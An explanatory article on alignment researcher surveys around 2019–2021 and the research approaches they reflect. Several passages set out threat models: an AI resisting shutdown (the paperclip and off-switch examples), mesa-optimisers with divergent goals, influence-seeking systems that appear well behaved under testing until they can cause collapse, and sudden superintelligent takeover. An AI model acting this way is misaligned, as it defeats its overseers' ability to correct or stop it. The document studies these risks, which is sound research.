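# Surveys of AI alignment researchers around 2019–2021: what they show about risk and research directions

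## The field and its competing approaches when GPT-3 appeared

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their designers or users intend. By 2020 a small community of researchers worked on it, many of them because they thought a sufficiently capable system with the wrong aims could permanently ruin humanity's prospects. Two surveys polled this community in the twelve months after OpenAI published its language model GPT-3. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Carlier, Clarke and Schuett, 2021) asked in August 2020 which kinds of catastrophe researchers found most likely, and *“Existential risk from AI” survey results* (Bensinger, 2021) asked in May 2021 how likely a catastrophe was. Understanding the answers requires knowing the respondents' vocabulary and the lines of research that competed for their time.

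### Alignment and existential risk

The word "alignment" had no single meaning in the field. In *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of the subject, Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone (2023) count a system as aligned if it behaves according to the values of a particular entity, which may be a person, an institution or humanity as a whole. In April 2018 Paul Christiano proposed a narrower definition, under which a system is aligned with its operator when it is trying to do what the operator wants. An assistant that buys apples for someone who prefers oranges is still aligned on this definition, because it is trying to do what the person wants and is only mistaken about what that is. Critics objected that the definition excluded urgent problems, such as helping people work out their values, and made them look less pressing. Christiano conceded that it is unclear how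 to apply a word like "trying" to a machine-learning system.

An existential risk is a chance of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of the future's value, which includes people surviving but losing control of their future for good. The best-known argument that failed alignment poses such a risk comes from the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. In his illustration, retold by Burden and colleagues, a superintelligent system given the task of making as many paperclips as possible turns the Earth and everyone on it into a paperclip factory. A capable system with almost any goal has reason to gather resources and to stop its overseers from switching it off, since otherwise it will achieve less of the goal. Bostrom added that any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, so greater intelligence would not correct the goal. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*,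 observes that most discussion has concerned abrupt events of this kind, and argues that a series of smaller, connected disruptions could also push civilisation past a critical threshold.

Bensinger sent his survey to people connected with six organisations, four of which also appear on the longer list that Carlier and colleagues used. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is the oldest of the six. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which at first hoped to build safe advanced AI itself. Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005 to study threats to humanity's survival and other large questions about its future. The computer scientist Stuart Russell leads the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley. OpenAI, in San Francisco, and DeepMind, a London laboratory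 that belongs to Google's parent company, build AI systems and also employed alignment researchers. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, funded much of this research and had its own researchers.

### Christiano's case for prosaic alignment

Prosaic alignment is alignment research that assumes people will build advanced AI by scaling up known machine-learning methods. Christiano made the case for it in November 2016, three and a half years before GPT-3, and later ran OpenAI's language model alignment team (Filan, 2021).

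Christiano started from the possibility of building artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly the breadth of human ability, without any qualitatively new idea about how intelligence works. A large neural network might reproduce the quick, intuitive part of human thought, and simple additions such as memory and attention might supply the rest. He called this kind of AGI "prosaic".

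He expected its builders to train it by reinforcement learning, in which a system receives a numerical reward for its actions and learns to repeat those that earned it. This requires a reward that a computer can calculate. Profit is easy to calculate, and he imagined autonomous organisations that use reinforcement learning to maximise it. While these organisations are weak, law and ownership keep them useful, because the shareholders control the hardware and the reward signal and so collect the gains. Once the organisations can overpower both their owners and the police, there is no ready way to make them represent the shareholders' interests, let alone anyone else's. People could agree to deploy only systems weak enough to control, but anyone who broke the agreement would gain an economic advantage, and a few defectors with very powerful systems might soon overtake the honest majority.

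That is a reason to worry, but it leaves open whether research should start before such systems exist. Christiano said that alignment proposals depend only weakly on details such as a network's architecture. Even if each possible design needed its own alignment method, researchers who worked on the most likely design now would have some probability *p* of working on the right problem, so knowing the design in advance would multiply the value of their work by at most 1/*p*. With four equally likely designs, starting early would reduce the value of the work by a factor of four. That loss matters but is no reason to wait, particularly as he thought there were few plausible designs.

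Christiano put the chance of prosaic AGI above 10%, and guessed that a forecaster in 1990, if forced to describe a concrete way AGI might work, could easily have put 10 to 20% on the same family of methods. He thought an hour of alignment work might be worth ten times as much if AGI came within fifteen years as it would if AGI came later, because fewer people would have worked on the problem by then, and AGI that came early was also more likely to be prosaic. These figures were guesses, and he based the tenfold one only on a rule of thumb about diminishing returns. His argument depends more on the premise that even if AGI needs a new idea, it will probably also use many existing techniques, and whatever makes those techniques hard to align will still need a solution.

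Some researchers, chiefly at MIRI, thought that aligning prosaic AGI was probably infeasible. They believed that people would first need a much deeper understanding of intelligence, and that anyone who built AGI without it would be in serious trouble. Much of their pessimism arose because even the makers of neural networks cannot read their inner workings. They also doubted that training a system for some behaviour produces exactly that behaviour, rather than something that mostly matches it but departs from it in strange places. Christiano replied that a claim of impossibility has to cover every solution anyone might ever find, and that no argument he had seen came near that standard. He added that if the pessimists were right, the world badly needed to know, since it would then have to rely on coordination among governments and companies. His reply gives a good reason to do the research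 but does little to show that it will succeed, which he did not claim.

AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano* traces part of the disagreement to different standards of success. By its account, MIRI wanted a guarantee that nobody ever creates an unaligned intelligence, while Christiano wanted to leave the next generation of intelligences in at least as good a position as humans had been in. People with such different standards can disagree about whether the same technique works.

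### Agent foundations and value learning

Agent foundations is mathematical and philosophical research on idealised agents, done mainly at MIRI. The off-switch problem, which Burden and colleagues summarise from work by Soares and others, illustrates the style. An agent that maximises expected utility picks whichever action has the highest value on average. If it has a shutdown button, its designer must decide how much value the agent attaches to someone pressing it. If the value is too low, the agent will resist shutdown, and if it is too high, the agent will force its overseers to press the button. A designer may try to balance the two so that the agent is indifferent, but then it has an incentive to take large gambles and fall back on shutdown whenever the result is less than excellent. The argument does not depend on neural networks or training data, which appeals to people who think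 that nobody yet knows what advanced AI will look like.

MIRI also worked on aligning advanced machine-learning systems. Taylor and colleagues (2016) set out eight research areas for this, and asked for solutions that would also hold for systems far more capable than any that then existed. This ruled out methods that depended on the system not knowing some fact it could discover. MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, the write-up of a 2016 conference talk, opens by calling it plausible that future AGI will share many qualities with current machine learning. In June 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Amodei, Olah and colleagues, listed five practical problems in preventing accidents in machine-learning systems, such as harmful side effects and the exploitation of a badly chosen reward. Its six authors, including Christiano, came from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and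 Berkeley. A respondent's employer is therefore only a rough guide to the approach they favoured.

Value learning, the third approach with a substantial following, aims to have a system infer what people want from their behaviour. CHAI is the group best known for it. This is difficult because behaviour reflects people's mistakes as well as their values. Someone who plays a losing chess move probably wanted to win, but an observer can't tell that from the move alone. A system that treats every move as a deliberate choice will at best learn to play as well as the person it observes. To do better than people, it needs a model of how they make mistakes. One remedy is to keep the system uncertain about human values and let it revise its estimate as it watches and interacts with people. This works if the designers specify everything correctly, including the model of human error.

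Value learning and prosaic alignment overlap, since a value learner may well be an ordinary neural network. In a talk he gave while at OpenAI, Christiano treated inferring human preferences and verifying the properties of advanced systems as subgoals of one project.

Each approach would treat a system that learns to imitate human writing differently. Researchers in prosaic alignment take the system roughly as it is and ask what further training would make a much larger version useful and honest. Imitation alone will not do that, because a perfect imitator repeats the errors of the people it imitates. People might score the system's answers and train it on the scores, until the answers become too difficult for people to judge. Two copies of the system might then argue opposite sides in front of a human judge, in the hope that each will expose the other's false claims. Researchers in value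 learning treat the text as evidence about what its writers wanted, and have to decide which sentences express their considered wishes and which express haste, spite or confusion. Researchers in agent foundations study ideal predictors in general, however they are built. If people act on a predictor's forecasts, a forecast of a bank run may cause the run, so several different forecasts could each prove accurate, and it is unclear what determines which one the predictor would give.

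### GPT-2 and GPT-3

In 2016, a system that could imitate human writing was still largely hypothetical. On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) describes training it only to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. GPT-2 still showed rudimentary ability in reading comprehension, translation and summarisation without being trained for those tasks. It scored 70.7% on the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of common sense that requires working out what a pronoun refers to. The previous record was 63.7%, and humans scored above 92%. On familiar topics it produced reasonable passages about half the time, and it sometimes made errors such as describing fires burning under water. OpenAI at first withheld the full model because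 it feared misuse, then released larger versions in stages from May 2019.

In the announcement, OpenAI said it expected performance on these tasks to rise further with more computing power and data, and noted that others had published similar hypotheses. The idea behind GPT-3 was therefore public fifteen months before GPT-3 itself, and anyone in the alignment community could have adopted or dismissed it.

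OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper on 28 May 2020 and opened the model to a limited group of outside users in June. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2 and about ten times as many as the 17-billion-parameter model Microsoft had introduced that February. According to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), GPT-3 was new mainly in how it took on new tasks. Earlier systems usually needed fresh training for each one. With GPT-3, a user could type a few examples, say three English words each followed by its French translation, then a fourth English word alone, and the model would continue the pattern with its parameters unchanged. On some tests it came close to or beat specially trained systems. It could also write news articles that people had difficulty telling from human ones. It still did poorly on some datasets, and OpenAI's researchers acknowledged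 problems with their method that arose from training on large amounts of web text.

### What a survey could show

In GPT-3, a known method applied at a much larger scale acquired abilities that nobody had trained into it one by one, which was the sort of evidence Christiano had anticipated in his 2016 argument. Whether GPT-3 won the field over to prosaic alignment depends on whether researchers already took prosaic approaches seriously before May 2020, and their survey answers are the obvious place to check.

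The phrase "took seriously" can cover different beliefs. One researcher might expect known methods to lead to AGI. Another might doubt that but accept Christiano's argument that alignment work on known methods is worth doing even if they have only a modest chance of leading to AGI. A third might be sure that known methods will lead to AGI and that nobody can align the result. GPT-3 was mainly evidence about how far known methods would go, and much less about whether anyone could make the resulting systems safe.

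The surveys give only indirect evidence of how researchers viewed these approaches when GPT-3 appeared. Both came after GPT-3, the earlier by only two or three months, so neither recorded opinion from before its release. Neither had respondents rank research agendas such as value learning or debate, and Carlier and colleagues said plainly that they had not set out to learn respondents' views on interventions. A respondent who thinks a catastrophe from ordinary machine-learning systems is likely presumably expects such systems to become powerful, but that answer alone does not show whether the respondent would spend money on prosaic alignment, agent foundations or a treaty.

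Four statistical terms recur in the surveys. The response rate is the number of people who answered divided by the number who were asked. Non-response bias is the error that arises when people who answer hold different views from those who do not, and it can be larger when the response rate is low. The median is the middle answer when all the answers are ranked, so one extreme answer has little effect on it. A conditional probability is the probability of one thing given that another has happened. If a respondent puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10%, and the chance that war was the cause, given a catastrophe, at 30%, the implied chance of an AI catastrophe through war is 3%. Someone who thinks a catastrophe is nearly certain could give the same 30% conditional probability.

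## What was on record before GPT-3

A large survey in autumn 2019 polled machine-learning researchers in general, few of whom worked on alignment. The views of alignment researchers from before GPT-3 are recorded less systematically, in a literature review, a diagram of the field's disputes and a set of interviews.

### Machine-learning researchers in 2019

Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues ran a survey from 16 September to 13 October 2019 and reported it in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). They emailed 3,030 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. Some had papers at the 2018 conferences, and others had published there in 2015 and answered an earlier survey in 2016. In all, 524 people (17%) answered at least part of the questionnaire.

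Zhang and colleagues told respondents that AI safety research tries to make AI systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what their operator intends. Their examples were making algorithms interpretable to humans, making systems robust to unfamiliar or deliberately misleading inputs, and ensuring that a system's behaviour matches its operator's intentions. They then asked whether the tech industry, academia, governments and others should prioritise this research more or less than they did at the time, with five options from "much less" to "much more". Sixty-eight percent said it should get more priority.

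Of these examples, only matching the operator's intentions is alignment. A researcher who wanted image classifiers that are harder to fool could ask for much more safety research without holding any view about AGI. In 2016, Katja Grace and colleagues asked a similar question, but they defined safety research by its aim of minimising the risks of AI and listed long-term existential risk among the examples. In that survey, 47% wanted safety research to have more priority. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the change of definition may account for the difference between the two results.

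Respondents also rated their familiarity with AI safety research on a scale whose top point meant "very familiar", for instance from having worked on it. Only 15% chose the top point, and because the definition was so broad, many of them may have worked on robustness or interpretability. The survey was also unlikely to capture the alignment community, because it recruited people by email through their conference papers, while much of the debate about alignment took place in online posts.

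The response rate is a smaller concern. Zhang and colleagues compared respondents with a random sample of 446 people who had not responded. Respondents were more likely to work in academia (80% vs. 68%) and to be PhD students (33% vs. 20%), and they had fewer citations. The team found no concerning level of response bias, but the comparison covered only careers and demographics, so it could not detect whether people who cared about the social effects of AI were more likely to respond. The survey is decent evidence that machine-learning researchers supported safety work, broadly defined, but it provides almost no evidence about which alignment approaches they preferred.

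### Shah's review of alignment research

Rohin Shah, then a PhD student at CHAI who wrote a newsletter about alignment research, published a review of the field on 28 January 2020, four months before the GPT-3 paper. He estimated that he had about 500 articles to choose from, mostly from 2019, and linked to more than 300 of them. The review starts with the arguments for and against AI being dangerous, then covers agency, value learning, robustness, and methods for overseeing systems more capable than people. Shorter parts cover interpretability, limiting an AI's side effects, decision theory and forecasting.

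The part on overseeing more capable systems centres on iterated amplification, a method Christiano developed, and on debate between two copies of a system. Amplification starts with a weak system that people trust. A person splits a hard question into easier ones, gives those to copies of the system and combines the answers, which should yield a better answer than the system could produce alone. Training then produces a faster system that gives answers of the same quality, and the cycle repeats with the stronger system. Both methods assume that an enormous tree of people, each handling a small piece of a problem, could do any task that matters, which researchers called factored cognition. Shah thought either both methods would work or neither would, since both try to reach the answer such a tree would give.

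Amplification, debate and the assumptions behind them take up roughly a thousand of the review's 8,300 words. The two topics closest to agent foundations, embedded agency and decision theory, get about three hundred. Embedded agency treats an agent as part of the world it acts on, whereas standard theory places it outside. On decision theory, Shah listed some posts and said he did not follow the subject closely. Learning from human feedback appears in several places. Shah listed practical work on learning human preferences and noted that he had left out many recent papers because the area was so large. He also covered recursive reward modelling, in which AI systems help people evaluate tasks they could not judge unaided, and those evaluations are used to train the next system.

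The share of Shah's review given to each topic is a poor guide to what researchers favoured. Shah warned that the order of topics did not reflect their importance. He preferred articles with a conceptual insight to papers that improved a measured result, and he barely covered interpretability and adversarial examples, mainly because he had not kept up with them. His choices therefore gave less space to ordinary machine-learning work as well as to decision theory. The review is still good evidence that prosaic approaches had a substantial literature and active critics before GPT-3.

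Some critics doubted factored cognition, which splits a problem among a tree of people, because they thought hard problems require one person to hold a great deal in mind at once or depend on flashes of insight that can't be divided into steps. A possible reply is that people in the tree may use a rule of thumb because it works, even if nobody can explain it. Another dispute concerned corrigible systems, which help their overseers stay in control and shut down when asked. One proposal was to search for situations in which a system stops being corrigible and train it on them. Critics answered that a system trained by machine learning would never learn the intended concept in the first place. Shah was unpersuaded because the purpose of such training is to find where the concept breaks down.

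Shah's review also shows that researchers were already arguing about scale. He reported that the computing power used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, and that there was a strong case that the most effective methods so far were those that could use more of it. A sceptic could argue that current methods lacked something essential, such as causal reasoning, that no amount of computing power would supply. Shah replied that some neural network could probably represent any such ability, so the question was how large it had to be and how long training would take to find it. He did not count how many researchers held each view. He also noted that two posts had argued forcefully that AI would improve gradually rather than in a sudden jump, and had met little response although many researchers disagreed, so published arguments alone would have made the gradual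 view look more dominant than it was.

### The 2019 map of hypotheses

*Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment* (Cottier and Shah, August 2019) was the clearest statement of how the approaches depended on beliefs about AI. It contains a diagram of the field's controversial hypotheses, with arrows showing which ideas support which others. The diagram includes no probabilities and covers only risks from systems that work against humans, so it leaves out misuse.

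Cottier and Shah devoted one box to whether contemporary machine learning scales to general human-level ability without fundamental changes in its assumptions or methods, and listed Christiano's essay on prosaic alignment first in the related reading. They thought the value of current machine-learning safety work for the most serious problems depended strongly on the answer. They reported that supporters of such work accepted this and argued, much as Christiano had, that the chance it would be relevant made it worthwhile.

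They gave two reasons why someone might choose foundational research instead. The person might not be confident enough that machine learning will scale, or might think that a satisfactory solution to alignment requires deep insights about intelligence whether or not machine learning scales. Someone who held the second view could have been astonished by GPT-3 and still had no reason to leave agent foundations.

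Cottier and Shah also wrote that a large part of the community still expected some kind of sudden jump in AI capabilities, but that this share had apparently fallen significantly in the previous few years. This was the impression of two well-placed observers, who had no count to support it. They credited writing by Christiano and Grace as a key influence, and could not tell whether people had changed their minds or newcomers had arrived with different views. Gradual progress would leave time to find and correct mistakes, so a belief in it favours prosaic methods. If Cottier and Shah's impression was right, part of the movement towards such methods preceded GPT-3.

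### The AI Impacts interviews

Numerical estimates come from interviews that AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, conducted in 2019 with Christiano, Shah, Adam Gleave (also a PhD student at CHAI), the computer scientist Ernest Davis and the economist Robin Hanson. Bergal (2020) explains in *Takeaways from safety by default interviews* that the project sought out people who were relatively optimistic that advanced AI would be developed safely. None of the five was from MIRI.

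In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (6 August 2019), Shah guessed there was about a 90% chance that advanced AI would not cause human extinction by working against people, even if those concerned about the long-term future did nothing more. He called himself optimistic relative to alignment researchers. His main reason was that he expected AI to improve gradually, so that early failures would be survivable and developers would learn from them. If a system went from below human level to vastly above it within a week, he would put the chance of doom at around 70%, though he trusted that figure even less than the others. His 90% estimate also excluded other routes to existential catastrophe, such as people slowly ceding control of the economy to AI systems, which he thought entirely possible.

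Shah gave a 50% chance of AGI within two decades, and a 30 to 40% chance of reaching it in that time with essentially current techniques (deep learning and perhaps reinforcement learning) and a lot more computing power. He imagined training a system on such a wide range of tasks that it would rarely face a completely unfamiliar one. GPT-3 later matched this picture in breadth, but it was trained to predict text, and Shah had thought reinforcement learning was the more likely route. When Bergal pointed out that his picture assumed there would be enough computing power, he conceded that he had no good reasons to believe there would be and that perhaps he should lower his estimates a little.

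Shah was fairly confident in prosaic AGI by the standards of 2019, but he still saw an alignment problem in it. If AGI did come that way, he thought it was about 70% likely to be a mesa-optimiser, a trained system that itself searches for ways to achieve some goal. His example was a program that learns noughts and crosses. Training may first find rules of thumb, such as taking the centre square, and later find a program that works through every possible continuation and picks a winning one. The worry is that such a system's goal may differ from the one its designers trained it for, and the difference may not show until circumstances change.

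Gleave was more doubtful about current methods. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Adam Gleave*, from 27 August 2019, he put the chance that AGI was only a small step from existing techniques at 10 to 20%. He pointed to weak memory, difficulty transferring skills between tasks, and systems' need for huge amounts of data. He also thought that deep learning was slowing down. His estimate rose to 40 or 50% under a looser definition that allowed new algorithms, as long as a typical AI researcher of the day could follow a thesis describing them. He thought existing algorithms might do much better with ten thousand times the computing power, though.

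Gleave gave about a 10% chance that alignment was as hard as MIRI argued, in which case he thought there was probably nothing to be done, and a 20 to 30% chance that the problem would be solved by default. That left a 60 to 70% chance that safety work makes a difference. Separately, he estimated a 60 to 70% chance that advanced AI, once it existed, would pose a significant risk of harm without additional safety efforts. AI Impacts also interviewed Christiano, on 13 August, and he said "maybe I think AI alignment per se is like 10% doominess", adding that this was a lot.

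Shah's remaining 10% was an estimate of extinction without extra intervention, while Christiano's 10% was a loose figure for how much of the future people might lose by failing at alignment, so the matching numbers don't show agreement. Gleave's 60 to 70% is for a risk of harm, which need not mean extinction. The figures for current techniques aren't comparable either, since Shah's has a deadline of two decades and Gleave's has none. Averaging any of these estimates would not give a meaningful result.

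The interviews show what the interviewees believed and why, but not how common those views were among alignment researchers. Nine months before GPT-3, two students in the same group disagreed about how far current methods would go, and neither thought the matter settled. Because the interviewees were selected for their optimism, they are a worse sample for judging levels of risk than a small random one. The selection may also have skewed the views on methods, since all five interviewees seemed to reject a sudden jump to AGI. Bergal also found that much of their optimism came from expectations about how AI researchers and institutions would behave, which she thought economists or sociologists might be better placed to judge.

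People in the field were unsure how typical these views were. *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, described Shah's 90% as unusually large, and a commenter questioned whether it was unusual among people who worked full-time on AI safety. Christiano told his interviewers that very few machine-learning researchers shared MIRI's intuitions about the difficulty of the problem, and that even most of the sympathetic people who had tried to understand those intuitions had failed. Gleave said it bothered him that he did not know why others disagreed with him.

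## The August 2020 survey of risk scenarios

In August 2020, Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett asked a much larger group than the 2019 interviewees which kinds of AI catastrophe they found most likely. They published a summary of the answers, *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, on 8 June 2021, without the full paper. In May 2023, AI Impacts' *AI Risk Surveys* listed only two surveys of AI safety and governance experts, this one and Bensinger's.

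The organisers ran the survey because it was no longer clear which risk scenarios experts believed. Critics had attacked the original scenarios described by Bostrom and Yudkowsky, and other writers had proposed alternatives, mostly in blog posts that were less detailed than a book and had not been peer reviewed. The organisers hoped the answers would show which scenarios deserved closer analysis and help researchers who disagreed to understand one another.

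### The sample and the questionnaire

The organisers invited 135 people, and 75 (56%) answered. They wanted people who had taken time to form their own views about existential risk from AI. They invited researchers at MIRI, CHAI, the Future of Humanity Institute, Open Philanthropy, AI Impacts, the Center on Long-Term Risk, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington, the Future of Life Institute, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, the Partnership on AI, and Mila, a machine-learning institute in Montreal. They also invited some independent researchers. Several of these groups work mainly on policy or on global risks in general, so the respondents included both alignment researchers and people who study how governments and companies should handle AI.

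The published list names neither OpenAI nor DeepMind, though it is introduced by the word "including" and so might be incomplete. Bensinger, comparing the two samples in an exchange with one of the organisers, wrote that this survey had not gone to OpenAI, to people who had recently left it, or to DeepMind. An independent researcher on the list may once have worked at one of these laboratories, but it seems that no current employee received an invitation. The survey therefore missed the alignment researchers who worked closest to GPT-3. MIRI was on the list, but only one of the 43 respondents who gave an affiliation named it. The other 32 respondents gave no affiliation.

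Before the launch, the organisers revised the questions in about ten walkthroughs. In each, a tester filled in the questionnaire during a call and said aloud whatever seemed confusing. Testers were good at finding flaws but not at fixing them. Several times the organisers made a change that one tester wanted, and the next tester asked them to undo it. They went back and forth like this over whether the scenarios should be mutually exclusive, an issue that became one of the main complaints about the finished survey.

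Respondents chose their probabilities from a list instead of typing them, because the organisers had heard that people reason badly about very small numbers. For the overall chance of a catastrophe, the list had 33 options from 0.0001% to 100%. Fourteen were below 10% and only two were above 90%. Bensinger objected that respondents would infer from such a list that low answers are normal.

The organisers also asked people not to estimate any scenario they had thought about for less than an hour. The rule kept out snap judgments, but it may have skewed each scenario's figures towards the views of people who found it worth an hour of thought. Clarke later made the general point that people who have thought about a scenario at length are more likely to take it seriously. The summary does not give the number of answers for each scenario, so nobody outside the team can tell how many people the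 rule excluded.

### The five scenarios and where they came from

Respondents had to suppose that an existential catastrophe due to AI had occurred. They then estimated the probability of each of five scenarios and of a catch-all called "other scenarios". The organisers picked the five scenarios most prominent in earlier discussion.

In the "Superintelligence" scenario, a single AI system with goals hostile to humanity quickly becomes able to dominate the world, and the future contains very little of what people value. This scenario differs from the others in its speed, with the system going from roughly human ability to far beyond it before anyone can respond. In Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, the blogger Scott Alexander gives two ways this might happen. Systems slightly better than people might speed up AI research themselves, or ability might rise steeply with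 spending, so that if $10,000 of computing power buys a system with an IQ of 100, $50,000 buys one with an IQ of 500. The scenario's name comes from Bostrom's 2014 book, but the organisers later decided that the label was probably a mistake, because the book contains many scenarios and this is only the one most readers remember.

The organisers took two more scenarios from Christiano's March 2019 essay *What failure looks like*, one from each part. Christiano thought failure would probably not look like a malicious system taking its creators by surprise, although he expected something closer to that if AI improved fast enough.

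Part 1 concerns goals that are easy to measure. Someone who wants to persuade Bob to vote for Alice can try many approaches and keep the ones that work. This kind of trial and error does not work for helping Bob decide whether Alice would create the kind of society he wants, because no quick measurement separates good help from bad. Machine learning widens the gap between the two kinds of goal because it lets people try a huge number of strategies for any goal they can measure. Police forces that use it to reduce complaints and make people feel secure may end up suppressing complaints and hiding their own failures. Investors may be surrounded by advisers who manipulate them into thinking their money is changing the world. For a while people notice such problems and choose better measures, but eventually that job also becomes too complicated for human reasoning, and they hand it to trial and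 error as well. People grow richer for some time, and states that slow down fall behind. There may be no moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong.

Part 1 makes a modest assumption about training, namely that developers train systems against a measurable objective and the systems become good at achieving it. The harm arises because the objective is a stand-in for what people want.

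In Part 2, Christiano describes machine learning as a search through an enormous number of policies, or ways of choosing what to do, that keeps and refines the ones that score well. Once the search reaches policies that understand the world, some of them may seek influence for its own sake, even though nobody intended this. These policies will also score well, because doing well in training is a good way to gain influence. Training scores therefore can't be used to tell a system that wants to help from one that is waiting for an opportunity.

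Christiano did not know how often influence-seeking systems would appear. They might be common because many different goals lead to seeking influence, while the intended goal is a narrow target. But training changes policies gradually, so it may find one that does roughly the right thing before any influence-seeker is sophisticated enough to score well. Later, making a policy slightly more influence-seeking could raise its score as much as improving its grasp of the goal. He thought it very plausible that influence-seekers would appear by default, and possible, though less likely, that they would appear almost every time even if developers tried hard to prevent it. Testing for good behaviour might not help, since it favours the systems that are best at appearing well behaved. Influence-seekers would stay useful and look harmless until the world depended on them so much that it could not recover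 if many failed together. The collapse would probably come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack.

Both parts describe AI systems spread widely through the economy, which becomes less likely the faster AI improves. Both also assume that people develop these systems by searching for whatever performs well. Training neural networks is the obvious example, but Christiano wrote that the concern in Part 2 does not depend on the details of modern training. Engineers who improved an automated company by trial and error could produce the same result.

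The survey summarized each part of the essay in one sentence, which made Part 1 sound less severe. The questionnaire described people permanently losing "some influence" over the future, whereas in the essay they lose "any real ability to influence our society's trajectory". A catastrophe short of extinction had to involve a drastic loss to count as existential, so a careful respondent could have doubted whether losing some influence qualified.

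The War scenario came from Allan Dafoe's 2018 work on AI governance. In it, developments in AI cause or worsen a war between humans, and people's deliberate use of weapons causes the catastrophe. Alexander's examples are a country that gains a military lead through AI and presses its advantage before others catch up, rivals who attack first because they expect this, and AI that undermines nuclear deterrence. Misuse, taken from a 2016 piece by Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, covers any other intentional abuse of AI that ends in catastrophe. Terrorists might use it to invent a weapon, or a dictatorship might use it to crush dissent permanently.

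The organisers wrote exclusions into the descriptions of Part 1 and Misuse so that respondents would not count the same events twice. They wrote none for Part 2 and War, although Christiano expected the collapse in Part 2 to begin during a crisis, possibly a conflict between states. A respondent who pictured automated armies failing during a war could reasonably have put that scenario under either heading or both.

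### How respondents divided the probability

The median probability for each of the five named scenarios was between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "other scenarios" was 20%. The means were higher, between 15% and 18% for the named scenarios and 25% for "other". None of the named scenarios stands out on these averages, but the organisers noted that "Superintelligence" had received far more analysis than the rest.

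The six medians add up to between 70% and 82.5%, even though the six options are supposed to cover every possibility. Medians, unlike means, need not total 100%. If six respondents each put 50% on a different option and 10% on each of the other five, each option receives one answer of 50% and five of 10%. Its median is then 10% and its mean about 17%, so the six medians total 60% while the six means total 100%. Medians fall below means in this way when a minority of respondents give a scenario a large share and most give it a small one.

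The same imaginary group helps to explain why the survey's combined figure for misaligned AI taking control is higher than its separate medians suggest. The median combined probability for the three such scenarios ("Superintelligence" and both parts of Christiano's essay) was 50%, although their separate medians add up to less than 38%. In the imaginary group, three people each favour one of these scenarios and put 70% on the three together, while the other three people put 30% on them. The median of those six totals is 50%, but the separate medians add up to only 30%.

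The organisers read the 50% as a sign that misaligned AI was still a widespread worry but far from the only one. The true share may be somewhat higher, because some respondents described their "other scenarios" and at least a few of these were variations on the three takeover scenarios. Most of the other scenarios they described had no public write-up.

Individual answers varied far more than the averages. An even split among the six options would give each about 17%, but 96% of respondents gave at least one scenario 10% or less, 89% did so for at least two, and 64% for at least three. About half (51%) put at least two scenarios at 5% or below. For every scenario, at least one person gave an estimate of 70% or more. The middle half of the answers ran from 5% to 20% for "Superintelligence" and covered as much as 31 percentage points for some other options.

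The organisers also calculated the mean absolute deviation, the average distance between a respondent's answer and the mean. It was 13 percentage points for "Superintelligence" and between 9 and 18 points across the options. For comparison, they calculated that it would be about 28 points if respondents had split into six equal groups, each completely certain of a different option. In the imaginary group above, whose members lean towards different options, it would be about 11. The real answers are closer to this second case.

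Bensinger asked whether people who rated one scenario highly also tended to rate another highly, as they might if the field had divided into schools of thought. Clarke replied that there were only weak correlations between some pairs of scenarios, and that the one-hour rule might have hidden stronger ones.

Respondents had little confidence in their own numbers. Their median confidence was 2 on a scale from 0 (choosing answers at random) to 6 (as certain as one is about the odds of a fair die). This complicates the organisers' main conclusion, that researchers disagreed considerably about which scenarios were likely. When people are this unsure, two of them can answer 5% and 20% without firmly disagreeing. Some of the measured disagreement is probably variation that would appear even if the same person answered twice, but the survey data can't be used to estimate how much.

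Sixty-nine percent of respondents said they had lowered their estimate for the "Superintelligence" scenario since their first year in the field. This fits the shift away from sudden jumps that Cottier and Shah had reported a year earlier, but the organisers warned against reading too much into it. The estimates are shares of a total, so a person who comes to think war is more likely to happen first has to lower another share, even if a sudden takeover seems as plausible as ever. Almost all the alternatives had become prominent only in the previous four years or so, and people who joined earlier could have lowered their estimate for Bostrom's scenario simply because they had more alternatives to weigh against it. The question also covered each person's whole time in the field, so the answers don't show whether someone changed their mind after GPT-3 or in 2017.

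### The estimate of total risk

These figures all describe how a catastrophe would happen if there were one. The questionnaire also asked how likely a catastrophe was, but the published summary left out the answers. One of the organisers gave them in a comment on Bensinger's survey shortly before the summary appeared.

Respondents had to pick the option closest to their own estimate of the chance of "an existential catastrophe due to AI" at any time in the future. Following Bostrom, the questionnaire counted an event as an existential catastrophe if it wiped out intelligent life from Earth before its time, or if it did permanent and drastic damage to that life's prospects of a good future. A catastrophe counted as due to AI if it "could have been avoided had humanity's development, deployment or governance of AI been otherwise". This explicitly included catastrophes that AI caused directly,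 those to which it was a necessary contributor, and cases in which humanity survived but used AI so badly that it fell permanently and drastically short of its potential.

The mean answer was 23% and the median 10%. Alexander, who had seen the full paper, reported that answers ranged from 0.1% to 100%. For a catastrophe within the next fifty years, the mean was 12% and the median 5%. If the same people answered both questions, they placed, on average, almost half of the risk (11 of the 23 percentage points) more than fifty years away.

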